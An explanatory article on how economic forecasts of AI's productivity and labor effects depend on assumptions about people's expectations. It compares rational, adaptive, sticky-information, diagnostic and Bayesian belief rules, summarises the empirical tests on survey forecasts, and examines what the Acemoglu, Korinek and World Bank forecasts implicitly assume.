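# Expectation assumptions in forecasts of AI's economic and labor impact

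## Where expectations enter an economic forecast

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect an economy usually start with which tasks it can take over, how much cheaper it makes them and how fast firms adopt it. The forecaster then works out a path for output, prices, investment and jobs. But people save, borrow, build, hire and choose careers based on what they think is coming. Those choices affect the economy years before any gains arrive, and sometimes the gains never arrive. So a forecast also needs an expectation assumption, which describes the beliefs of what economists call *agents*, the households, firms, investors and workers whose decisions a model describes.

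If AI will raise productivity in five years, its effect on the economy this year depends on whether people expect it. If nobody does, very little changes, because households' pay and firms' costs stay the same. If everybody does, households have a reason to spend some of their higher future income now, and firms have a reason to prepare. The economy cannot yet produce more, so prices or interest rates have to rise. The same happens this year if everybody expects the gain and is wrong, because nobody finds out until year five.

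The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates the same productivity surge under two assumptions about expectations. The surge starts immediately, and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) grows 1 percentage point a year faster than normal for ten years. In one run, agents expect growth to return to normal the next quarter, every quarter. In the other, they know the whole path from the start. The central bank cuts its interest rate by about 0.75 percentage points in the first run and raises it by about 0.5 in the second, for as long as the surge lasts.

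Inflation falls by about as much either way, so the difference between the rates comes from the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps saving and investment in balance. People who know they will be richer want to spend now, before the extra output exists, and they will wait only if saving earns a higher return. This is a *general equilibrium* effect, one that appears only when prices, wages and interest rates adjust to everyone's decisions together. A single household with good prospects can borrow, but households cannot all borrow from one another at once, so the interest rate rises until they stop wanting to.

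Two officials who agree on what AI will do to productivity could still favor different interest rates if one of them thinks the public is already spending the expected gains. In May 2026 Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, asked whether the US economy was more like 1995, when few people had noticed that productivity was accelerating, or 1999, when everyone had and share prices reflected it. Kevin Warsh, then the designated Fed chair, had argued that AI's benefits to supply justified low rates, as Axios reported in *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026).

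### Whose beliefs

It is easy to confuse the forecaster's own view of AI, the beliefs the forecaster gives the agents in the model, and the beliefs real people hold. The Chicago Fed's two runs use the same assumptions about AI in every quarter and differ only in what the agents believe. The direct evidence of what real people believe is survey expectations, which are the forecasts people or firms state when asked. Share prices and investment plans are indirect evidence.

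A forecaster who doubts that productivity growth will be high can still sensibly model households and firms as optimistic, if that is what they are. At the St. Louis Fed, for example, president Alberto Musalem (2026) reported in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of…*, a speech on monetary policy, that his staff put a 25% probability on the US having been in a high-growth productivity regime in the first quarter of that year. He also said that firms and investors clearly expected large gains, citing technology share prices and spending on AI equipment. *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by two of the bank's economists, had already simulated an economy in which households and firms become convinced that productivity will be substantially higher in a year.

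In the consumption model of *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026), an expected rise in income changes total consumption today by the same amount whether the belief is accurate or distorted. Accuracy matters later, when income turns out higher or lower than people expected. Consumption then responds to the surprise and to what people now expect for the following years.

The confusion does the most harm when a forecaster has a striking view of AI and unknowingly attributes it to everyone in the model. Someone who predicts a boom in 2031 and assumes that agents know the future has also assumed that the public agrees with the prediction today. A survey that the Chicago Fed cites partly supports this assumption. It found that the median economist, technology worker and member of the public each expect a significant boost to annual productivity growth within ten years. But expecting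 a boost is very different from knowing its path quarter by quarter.

### Rational expectations and its relatives

The standard way to assign beliefs is *rational expectations*, the assumption that agents' forecasts equal the model's own forecasts given the available information, so that nobody could have predicted their errors. For any variable x, such as a wage or the level of TFP:

xᵉ(t+1) = E[ x(t+1) | I(t) ]

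Under rational expectations, what agents at time t expect x to be next period equals the model's average prediction for x, given the information I(t) that agents have at time t. The forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast, is then zero on average and uncorrelated with anything in I(t).

The idea comes from John Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which explains it with a crop that farmers must plant before they know its price. Measure everything as a deviation from normal. Buyers demand −βp when the price is p, and farmers supply γpᵉ + u, where pᵉ is the price they expected at planting and u is the weather. Demand equals supply when

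p = −(γ/β)·pᵉ − u/β

The effects of weather average out to zero, so the model predicts a price of −(γ/β)·pᵉ, where pᵉ is the price farmers expect and both prices are measured relative to normal. If γ/β is one half and farmers expect a price 10 above normal, they plant more, and the model predicts a price 5 below normal. The expected and predicted prices match only when pᵉ = 0, so the rational expectation is the normal price. Weather still makes farmers wrong in any given year, but not in a direction anyone could have predicted.

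Muth argued that individual mistakes in business people's predictions cancel out on average, as long as the mistakes are not strongly correlated. He did not assume that business people solve his equations, or that their predictions are perfect or all alike. The condition about correlation matters for AI because people tend to pick up optimism about a new technology from one another.

*Perfect foresight* is rational expectations without uncertainty: agents know the whole future path, so xᵉ equals x. An *unanticipated shock* (economists often say "MIT shock") is a change nobody expected, but in many models it surprises agents only once, on the first day, and they have perfect foresight from then on. The Chicago Fed's perfect-foresight run works this way too, since it starts from an economy at rest whose agents had not prepared for the surge. Its other run needs a new surprise every quarter.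 According to a reply in *MIT shocks in deterministic environment*, a thread on the user forum for the modeling software Dynare, a single perfect-foresight simulation cannot contain a sequence of surprises, because agents would know all of them in advance. So "unanticipated" can mean that agents foresee the rest of a ten-year AI boom once it begins, or that the boom keeps surprising them. With a gradual technology, the choice between these two beliefs determines most of the early response.

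A *news shock* is information today about a change that will arrive later or may never arrive. In the St. Louis Fed simulation, the news is that productivity will rise four quarters from now. Output and inflation rise immediately, although productivity has not changed. The economists ran the simulation twice, once with the gains arriving on time and once with no gains. The two runs are identical through the third quarter. In the fourth, output and investment growth drop abruptly in the run without gains. In *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025) treat the emergence of AI as news of this kind. They estimate from past data that total factor productivity (TFP) barely moves at first, while the rest of the economy responds sooner because people feel wealthier.

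### Why economists adopted it

Muth gave practical reasons for assuming rational expectations. The same principle would apply to every market, and a modeler could still add biases or missing information to it. He also argued that if an economist's model predicted prices better than firms did, the economist could make money by speculating, running a firm or selling the forecasts, and the advantage would disappear as people used it.

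Rational expectations won over macroeconomists in the 1970s largely because it imposed discipline. Earlier modelers had to choose a formula for expectations, and a different formula could produce a different result. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja 2005), Sargent, one of the economists who brought rational expectations into macroeconomics, said that the new assumption made beliefs "among the outcomes of our theorizing" rather than inputs, which left modelers no formula to adjust. He called this a "communism of models" because the agents, the economist studying them and God all share the same model. Sargent acknowledged that such a model has no room for people who disagree about how the economy works. A forecaster who is more excited about AI than the public, or less, therefore cannot represent that difference in the model.

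The other reason is the Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters then estimated equations from past data and ran alternative policies through them. Lucas objected that the equations described how people behaved given what they expected at the time, and that a change in policy would change those expectations and therefore the equations.

His consumption example shows how this works. Suppose households spend in proportion to their permanent income, a weighted average of all the income they expect from now on:

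permanent income = (1 − β)·[ y(t) + β·E y(t+1) + β²·E y(t+2) + … ]

Here β, slightly below one, is the weight on next year relative to this year, and is unrelated to Muth's β. If income has varied unpredictably in the past, the best forecast of future income is an average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each year further back. An equation that links spending to past incomes will therefore fit the data well. If a permanent raise is then announced, households that understand the announcement increase their spending at once by the full amount. The fitted equation predicts only a gradual increase, because it was estimated from a period when any raise might have been temporary. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, it predicts a little over half of the true response in the first year and 88% in the third. If the raise grows by 2% a year, which is closer to what a productivity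 boom would bring, the predicted response settles at about 61% of the true one.

Lucas found bigger gaps for investment. A tax credit on new equipment gives a firm a mild reason to buy if the credit is permanent, but a strong reason to buy now if it will soon end. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, he compared a credit that firms believe is permanent with one that is typically off for five years and on for one. The temporary credit raised firms' desired capital stock by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one. In the extreme case of frequent, very brief credits, the ratio was about 7.

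Lucas's argument applies whenever something people need to forecast, such as productivity, starts to behave differently, not only when government policy changes. Relationships estimated for 2011 to 2019, when US labor productivity grew by 1.1% a year, may not hold once people expect AI to speed up that growth. But Lucas did not think that assuming rational expectations would always solve the forecaster's problem. He wrote that agents' responses become predictable only when agents and observers "share a common view" of the shocks, and he doubted that anyone could accurately assess an actual tax credit from 1962, because it had been so new to the firms that received it. AI is new in the same way. His critique is a strong reason not to hold beliefs fixed, but a much weaker reason to assume that people already have the right model of AI, which is why some economists prefer to model agents who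 learn or overreact.

### What the choice can change

Beliefs about AI enter a forecast through four kinds of decision. Households decide how much to save by comparing today's income with the income they expect later. Firms invest in data centers, chips and software that take years of sales to pay for themselves. When firms hire or adopt AI, they bear the costs of recruiting, retraining and reorganizing first, and the return depends on how long the job or the new process stays useful. Workers who train or choose an occupation give up time and pay now for wages they may earn for decades.

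In many models, expectations change the timing of AI's effects but not the long-run outcome. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) simulated a ten-year AI boost to productivity growth. They concluded that, for inflation, expectations matter "for path, not for destination". In the working paper of the same title, inflation falls at first if agents do not anticipate the gains and rises immediately if they do. The immediate rise also depends on how the central bank responds. In the Chicago Fed's perfect-foresight simulation, inflation falls because the central bank raises rates from the start. When the economists made the central bank wait until overheating appeared in the data, inflation rose first there too.

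The end point in such models does not depend on what agents believe, because the modeler fixes the productivity path in advance. The St. Louis Fed economists flag this as a limitation of their simulation, since productivity may depend on how quickly firms adopt existing tools. Musalem similarly argues that productivity gains come from deliberate spending on research and adoption, and that firms have to pay for new software, training and processes before a technology like AI pays off. If firms doubt the gains and hold back, some of the gains will not happen, which changes the forecast's long-run level as well as its timing. Workers who train for the wrong occupation may have a similar effect, since retraining is expensive for most of them.

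Musalem also cites work by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which high, bubble-like valuations feed back into AI funding, so the same technology could lead to more than one outcome. In such a case, assuming rational expectations does not produce a single forecast, because optimistic and pessimistic beliefs would each prove correct if widely held. The forecaster still has to assume which beliefs people hold.

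## How economists model beliefs, and how the models are tested

Economists who drop the assumption of rational expectations must replace it with a *belief rule*, the formula a model's agents use to turn information into forecasts. Suppose productivity has grown by 1% a year for as long as anyone remembers, and growth then rises permanently to 2%. Agents with rational expectations who know about the change immediately expect 2%. Under the most common alternatives, agents' growth forecasts after the first year of faster growth range from barely above 1% to 2.9%.

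### The main belief rules

The oldest alternative is *adaptive expectations*, in which agents correct their last forecast by a fraction α of its error:

xᵉ(t+1) = xᵉ(t) + α·[ x(t) − xᵉ(t) ]

If α is 30%, agents who expected 1% and saw 2% now expect 1.3%. If they keep seeing 2%, they expect 1.51% after two years, 1.66% after three, and 1.97% after ten. Their errors all have the same sign, so they could have improved their forecasts just by looking at their own record. In 1971 Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott objected that such mistakes are "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible".

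The formula also describes a statistician who estimates the average growth rate and always gives the newest figure the same weight. Economists call this constant-gain learning, and the weight is the gain. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) shows that if the gain instead shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of observations, agents are calculating the plain average of all their observations. That works well in a stable economy but badly after a break in the growth rate. After 50 years of 1% growth, such agents expect 1.02% after the first year of 2% growth and only 1.17% after ten years. Constant-gain learners notice the break much sooner, but they also keep reacting to temporary fluctuations.

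In the *sticky information* model that Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis introduced in 2002, people forecast rationally whenever they look at the news, but only a share s of them look in any period. The average forecast is then

average forecast today = s·(rational forecast today) + (1 − s)·(last period's average forecast)

where all three forecasts are of the same future outcome. If 30% of people update each year, the average belief is 1.3%, then 1.51%, then 1.66%, exactly as with adaptive expectations. But nobody actually expects 1.3%. After one year, 30% of people expect 2% and everyone else still expects 1%. Data on average beliefs cannot distinguish the two rules, and so economists also study individual forecasts.

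*Cognitive discounting* comes from Gabaix's *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model*, which describes agents as partly short-sighted about distant, unusual events. They start from the rational forecast and shrink it toward what they consider normal, x̄, and they shrink it more the further ahead they look:

xᵉ(t+k) = x̄ + mᵏ·( E[x(t+k)] − x̄ )

With m = 0.85 a year, agents give a gain five years away 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the weight a fully rational agent would. *Reconciling Empirics and Theory* estimates a much lower m of 0.4 per quarter, which leaves a gain one year away with less than 3% of that weight. Agents that short-sighted would hardly react to AI until its effects arrived. The modeler also has to choose the growth rate that agents consider normal. If that rate stays at 1% forever, they never fully accept that growth is now 2%.

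*Level-k reasoning*, which grew out of experiments on games, concerns what people think others will do. Agents may know exactly what productivity will be and still misjudge the general equilibrium response. Suppose news of faster growth directly raises spending by 1%, and each further 1% that people expect others to spend raises their own spending by 0.5%, because it will raise their incomes. If everybody reasons at level k, total spending rises by

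y(k) = 1 + 0.5·y(k−1), with y(0) = 0

People at level 1 assume nobody else reacts, so spending rises by 1%. People at level 2 assume everybody else is at level 1, and spending rises by 1.5%. At level 3 it rises by 1.75%. With rational expectations it rises by 2%, the only increase that matches what happens when everyone expects it.

*Bayesian learning* means revising the probabilities of several possibilities as evidence arrives. With two possibilities, high growth and low growth, the rule is

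new odds of high growth = old odds × (probability of the data if growth is high ÷ probability of the data if growth is low)

Suppose agents start with a 10% probability that growth has moved to 2%, and yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each year of exactly 2% growth then multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The probability rises to 15% after one such year, 33% after three and 94% after ten. These beliefs change slowly at first, fastest around the fifth year, and then slowly again, whereas adaptive beliefs change fastest at the start. If the standard deviation were half as large, the probability would be 45% after one year.

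Bayesian learners who start with the right probabilities are rational, even though their errors in this example all have the same sign. Over many episodes, including the more common ones in which growth did not change, their errors would average out. So a run of errors after one rare event does not prove that people are irrational. However, learners who consider only growth rates of 1% and 2% will never conclude that AI has raised growth to 4%, whatever the evidence.

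*Diagnostic expectations* exaggerate the latest news. *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations (2025)* traces the rule to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group if it is more frequent there than elsewhere. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this into a belief rule in 2018. Agents take the true probability of each outcome and multiply it by a distortion:

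distorted probability ∝ true probability × ( probability now ÷ probability before the news )^θ

Outcomes that have become more likely get too much weight, and θ measures how much. If the probabilities follow bell curves of equal width, the distortion just moves the average:

xᵉ(t+1) = E_t[x(t+1)] + θ·( E_t[x(t+1)] − E_{t−1}[x(t+1)] )

The term in brackets is the news, meaning the change in the rational forecast since last period. With θ = 0.9, agents first expect 2 + 0.9·(2 − 1) = 2.9%. A year later there is no further news, so they expect 2%, and their excess optimism disappears although nothing bad has happened. *Real Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) estimates θ at about 1 from data on US firms, including managers' profit forecasts.

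The table shows the growth rate that agents expect for the coming year, in percent, under each of these rules except level-k, which does not affect beliefs about productivity itself.

| Belief rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations, change known | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Adaptive, correcting 30% of each error | 1.30 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.97 |
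| Plain average, after 50 years of 1% growth | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Sticky information, 30% updating each year (average) | 1.30 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.97 |
| Cognitive discounting, 0.85 a year, with 1% as normal | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Bayesian learning, 10% initial probability | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.94 |
| Diagnostic, θ = 0.9 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The choice has a different effect if people learn today about faster growth that is still five years away. Adaptive agents keep expecting 1% until the faster growth arrives, because the data haven't changed. Agents who discount expect 1.44% for the fifth year, and diagnostic agents expect 2.9%. Bayesian learners respond to the extent that they find the announcement credible. A forecaster who gives agents adaptive expectations therefore rules out, by assumption, any spending or investment in anticipation of AI's gains.

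### Testing the rules on real forecasts

If people have rational expectations, nothing they knew when they made a forecast should help predict its error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed what has become the standard test. Economists take a forecast of some future outcome, such as inflation three quarters from now, and record how much it has changed since the previous quarter. They then regress the forecast error on that revision:

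x(t+h) − F_t[x(t+h)] = a + b·( F_t[x(t+h)] − F_{t−1}[x(t+h)] ) + noise

Here F_t is the forecast made at time t. If the slope b is zero, revisions do not predict errors. If b is positive, outcomes tend to exceed forecasts that have been raised, so forecasters revised too little. If b is negative, they revised too much.

In the productivity example, sticky information raises the average forecast from 1% to 1.3% in the first year, which leaves it 0.7 points too low. The ratio of the remaining error to the revision is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The ratio is the same the next year, when a revision of 0.21 points leaves an error of 0.49. Diagnostic agents raise their forecast by 1.9 points and end up 0.9 points too high, so their ratio in the first year is about −0.5.

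Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that when professional forecasters raised their average forecast of US inflation by 1 point, inflation typically came in 1.2 points above the new forecast (a slope of 1.2). If slow or noisy information is the only reason for this gap, forecasters gave new information about 45% of the weight it would deserve if everyone saw it clearly.

But the average forecast can underreact even when every forecaster is rational. Suppose growth will be 1 point higher than everybody thought, and each forecaster gets a private, unreliable hint of this. A rational forecaster allows for the unreliability and might move by only 40% of what the hint suggests. The errors in the hints cancel out across forecasters, so the average forecast rises by 0.4 points, which is too little. If each forecaster instead overreacts and moves by 60%, the average rises by 0.6 points and is still too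 low, although every forecaster moved 50% more than the hint justified. So a positive slope in average forecasts is evidence that people lack information, but not that they reason badly, and a test of rationality has to use individual forecasts.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test both ways. They used two US surveys, each with about 40 professional forecasters, and 22 series of forecasts up to 2016, some of which start in 1968. For average forecasts, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series. For individual forecasts it was negative in 14, and in 16 once they allowed for some forecasters being persistently more optimistic than others. Some of their slopes are:

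| Outcome forecast | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Business investment growth | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

They estimate θ at about 0.5 on average, which means that individuals react to news 50% more than they should. Individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates are clear exceptions, because forecasters react too little to their own news about them. Fuhrer, in a Boston Fed paper covering US and European professionals and US households, concluded that individuals significantly underreact to new information. The studies may disagree partly because they include different variables and years. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found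 an individual slope for inflation of 0.14 over 1968 to 2017, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but −0.26 from 1984 on. For unemployment, the slope was positive in both periods.

Typing errors and careless answers can also make individuals seem to overreact. A forecast that is too high by accident raises the revision and lowers the error, which produces a negative slope even without overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by using revisions for one date to predict errors for another, and the negative slope remained.

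Angeletos and colleagues argue that a single slope misses how people can react too little at first and too much later. They tracked average forecasts after the kinds of shock that explain most of the ups and downs in US unemployment and inflation. Forecasters were slow to notice each shock, and then expected its effects to last longer than they did. The errors changed sign after about four quarters for unemployment and about six for inflation. The pattern also appeared in a second survey of professionals, but it was much harder to see among households, whose inflation forecasts were too noisy to show a clear peak.

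The simplest explanation is that information reaches people slowly and that they extrapolate too much once they have it. Under cognitive discounting and level-k reasoning, people underestimate future effects, so they should keep underestimating them in later quarters rather than extrapolate too much. Adaptive expectations can produce the slow initial response, but cannot explain why individuals respond strongly to their own news, or why one person's revisions help predict another person's errors. *Reconciling Empirics and Theory* gets its very low estimate of m by fitting a whole model of the economy, partly to match the economy's slow response to shocks. Slow information would also produce a slow response, so that estimate is weaker evidence about beliefs than the forecasts are.

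People seem to overreact more when they look further ahead. In the table, individuals underreact when forecasting short-term interest rates and overreact when forecasting ten-year rates. Earlier studies found that stock analysts likewise underreact on next year's earnings and overreact on long-term earnings growth. Most of AI's expected gains are years away, so this evidence points toward overreaction in AI forecasts, although none of these tests involves a new technology. Company managers overreact as well. In *Real Credit Cycles*, Bordalo and colleagues studied almost 10,000 yearly profit forecasts from 1999 to 2018. When a firm's investment was higher than usual by 23% of its tangible assets, the next year's profit fell short of the manager's forecast by an extra 11% of those assets.

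### When agents would have to forecast everyone's wealth

The tests compare forecasts with outcomes. Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, raises a different objection, arguing that in models with unequal households, rational expectations would require people to make calculations that nobody makes.

In a model with one typical household, wages and interest rates depend on two numbers, the capital stock and the level of productivity, and agents forecast both. With unequal households, saving and work differ between rich and poor, so wages and interest rates depend on how income and wealth are distributed. To decide on a mortgage, a household with rational expectations has to forecast interest rates, which requires forecasting everyone's wealth and knowing how everyone else will save. Today's interest rate is not enough, because two economies with the same rate today but different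 distributions of wealth can have different rates tomorrow.

On a computer, the distribution might be a list of 100,000 numbers, and the household's best decision depends on all of them. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the "Master equation" or the "Monster equation". Moll asks how ordinary households could solve a problem that most economists' computers cannot. The problem would be just as hard in a forecast of AI's effects on inequality, because households would have to predict who will gain and who will lose from AI to predict their own wages and borrowing costs.

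Modelers often avoid the problem by assuming a single unanticipated shock followed by perfect foresight, or by using equations that treat the economy as roughly linear. Moll accepts that these methods make models solvable, but points out that they remove the uncertainty and sudden reversals that matter in a financial crisis. In a third method, by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, agents forecast from a few summary figures such as average wealth, but Moll doubts that people do this either.

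Moll proposes that agents should forecast wages and interest rates directly, using a rule that meets three conditions. The rule must make the model easier to solve, it must fit the evidence on how people form beliefs, and it must let beliefs respond when the economy or policy changes, as the Lucas critique requires. The usual versions of diagnostic expectations and cognitive discounting fail the first condition because they start from the rational forecast and then distort it, so agents would still need to solve the Monster equation. Moll suggests applying the same distortions to a simpler forecast instead.

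One way to forecast directly is to put people's survey answers into the model, an approach economists call temporary equilibrium with measured expectations. The modeler takes the wages and interest rates people say they expect and works out how much households with those beliefs would save and how much firms would invest. The modeler then finds today's wages and interest rates at which everyone's plans are compatible, and repeats these steps each period with new beliefs. Because beliefs come from outside the model, nobody in it has to forecast the distribution of wealth.

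*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* also puts survey forecasts of income and interest rates into standard household models. Spending usually responds slowly to shocks, and models with rational expectations need extra assumptions, such as strong habits, to reproduce this. When they use the survey forecasts, models of unequal households reproduce the slow response without those assumptions. A model with one typical household still does not, because that household's spending reacts too little to income.

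In the surveys, forecasters project current income forward. If income is falling gradually after a shock, they underestimate the decline at first and overestimate how long it will last. The paper explains this with Bayesian learners who cannot tell temporary shocks from lasting ones. When they mistake a temporary boost for a lasting one, they spend more, which raises everyone's income and seems to confirm their belief. The feedback is stronger when households spend a large share of any extra income.

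Measured expectations are less helpful for the distant future and for hypothetical cases. Most survey forecasts reach only a year or so ahead, so modelers have to assume what people expect for later years, when AI's largest effects may come. Moll warns against using today's survey answers to predict the effects of a new policy, since the policy would change the answers. The answers would also change if AI advanced much faster than people now expect. Some researchers instead ask people what they would expect in a hypothetical situation, but they need a new question for every scenario.

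### The case for keeping rational expectations

Sargent defends rational expectations for the discipline it imposes on modelers, which won over economists in the 1970s. He says that giving up the assumption leads into a "wilderness" of alternatives, because beliefs can differ from the one correct forecast in endless ways. Every other rule in the productivity example needed at least one number from outside the model, such as the 30% correction, the 0.85 discount or the 10% starting probability. A forecaster who wants a particular result can make an AI boom start early by choosing diagnostic expectations, or late by choosing a plain average of past growth.

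Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) reply that survey data can provide the missing discipline. Diagnostic expectations add only one number, which economists can estimate from people's forecasts. The estimates of 0.5 and about 1 would put the first-year belief in the example at 2.5% or 3%, a much narrower range than the choice between belief rules produces. But economists cannot yet use the surveys to settle on one rule, because individuals overreact to some variables and underreact to others.

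Experience may also make people more rational. If the crop farmers in Muth's market average past prices, their forecasts approach the rational one over time, and economists have proved similar results for more complicated models. The proofs assume a stable environment, and the forecasts can take a very long time to become rational. These results support assuming rational expectations about things people have forecast many times, such as the effect of the seasons on prices, but give little reason to assume them about AI. Moll cites experiments in which people playing games had less rational beliefs in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

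Defenders also doubt that survey answers reveal what people believe. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found that people who are unsure of an answer give probabilities closer to 50%. Unsure people therefore seem to fear high inflation when asked for the chance that it will exceed 10%, and to expect unusually low inflation when asked for the chance that it will exceed 0%. Questions about the probability of extreme outcomes from AI would have the same weakness. Professional forecasters have other reasons to give answers that differ from their beliefs. A forecaster has an incentive to stand out if only the most accurate one wins a prize, and one who fears looking erratic may revise too little. Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters' average errors were close to zero for most variables, which is evidence against a constant incentive to aim too high or too low, but less clearly against the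 incentives to stand out or to avoid looking erratic.

Even sincerely reported beliefs matter for a forecast only if people act on them. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) gave a representative panel of Americans different professional forecasts of the likelihood of a recession. People who received a gloomier forecast became more pessimistic about the economy and their own prospects, and they adjusted their spending plans and stock purchases. Changing the beliefs people report can therefore change what they do, at least for recessions, which most adults have lived through.

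## What existing AI forecasts assume about expectations

Forecasters who quantify AI's effect on the economy often don't state how they assume people form expectations, but readers can infer it from how the model treats time. Agents can prepare for AI's gains only if the model includes future periods and the agents can anticipate what happens in them. Some well-known forecasts fail one or both conditions.

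### A forecast without a future

In one of the most cited estimates, AI raises US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. To get this number, Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used Hulten's theorem, a result about competitive economies:

rise in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

For the first term, Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from other researchers' ratings of which tasks AI could do. Weighted by pay, these tasks make up 20% of US work. A study had found that computer vision would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all AI, which gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

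For the second term, he averaged the results of two experiments. People given ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service staff given an AI assistant worked 14% faster. He treated the average, 27%, as a saving in labor costs. Labor is 53.5% of total costs in the industries concerned, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%.

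He also considered that AI may help less with tasks where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. If 27% of the affected tasks are of this kind and AI cuts their labor costs by only 7%, the gain falls to 0.53%. Including a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, raises the original estimate to 0.89%. All three experiments tested early tools, such as ChatGPT-3.5, that are far weaker than today's.

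Acemoglu's calculation leaves out expectations because it treats the economy as "static". He compares an economy with AI to one without it, and no time passes in between. Hulten's theorem gives him a good reason to ignore how workers and machines move between tasks, since in an economy that already uses its resources well, such moves add very little to the gain from a small improvement. But the theorem holds the capital stock fixed, so he needs another assumption to get from TFP to GDP. If capital grows in proportion to output, GDP rises by about 1.16%. If investment responds as it did to earlier automation, the same technology raises GDP by up to 1.56%.

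Acemoglu notes that extra investment comes out of consumption, but his static model has no saving or investment decisions, so it cannot show when firms invest or when people consume less. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, a common estimate for the US, raising it by 1.16% costs about 4% of one year's GDP. That is 0.4% of GDP a year if firms spread the investment over ten years, but 2% a year if they expect the gains and invest it all in the first two.

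He argues that adding capital accumulation would not materially change his results. That is plausible for the total after ten years, but less so for the share of tasks in which firms find AI profitable (23%). If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, the share could reach 30% and the TFP gain could reach about 0.9%. The calculation also leaves out that firms that foresaw those lower costs would have a reason to wait before buying.

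### Agents who look only at the present

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does include time, simulating the US economy month by month to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The model sets AI's progress in advance and calculates the TFP gain at each date much as Acemoglu did. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it 40% of the time on those tasks, and each use lowers costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labor earns 60% of income, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%.

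GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, respectively. Even in the modest scenario, total factor productivity is 0.7% higher by 2030, slightly more than Acemoglu's upper limit for the gain over ten years.

The model has a future, but its agents hardly look at it:

- The capital stock rises by about 3% for every 1% that the current rental price of capital rises above normal. The researchers say that they do not explicitly model saving decisions.
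- Employers compare their current staff with the number they will want next month.
- Workers quit more often if it was easy to find a job last month.

Because investors and workers respond to the present or the recent past, and employers look one month ahead, the three scenarios are nearly identical at first, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. By 2030 the economy is growing by 15.4% a year in the extreme scenario and 2.4% in the modest one, yet people behave almost the same way in both in 2026. If households and firms had perfect foresight, the scenarios would differ from the first month, because those facing the extreme one would already be changing their plans.

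The capital rule also allows a large investment boom without requiring anyone to anticipate it. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The whole stock is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital costs about two years of output. The researchers chose a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because firms can raise money for computing equipment worldwide and build it in a year or two. But a firm that needs two years to build a data center has to forecast demand two years ahead.

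The amount of capital makes a large difference to wages. In the substantial scenario, capital becomes scarcer and its rental price rises by 4.6%, so the average wage is only about 1.9% higher than without AI. If capital kept up with demand and its price did not rise, the wage gain would be about 5.5%. If investors anticipated the scenario and built capital in advance, the gain would be closer to 5.5%.

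Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, and ran the model with the median answers. The results were close to the substantial scenario. The survey answers replaced the researchers' assumptions about AI but left the beliefs of the model's agents unchanged, so the simulation shows what would happen if the median respondent were right and nobody acted on that expectation in advance.

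The World Bank's forecast for Poland seems to work in a similar way. *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) estimates a real GDP gain of 1.3% to 12.1%, using an AI version of MANAGE, the bank's single-country economic model. The World Bank describes MANAGE as "recursive-dynamic", which means that the computer solves the model one period at a time. It finds the prices at which this year's markets balance, adds this year's investment to the capital stock, and then repeats the process for next year, so nothing that will happen in 2035 can affect a decision in 2027.

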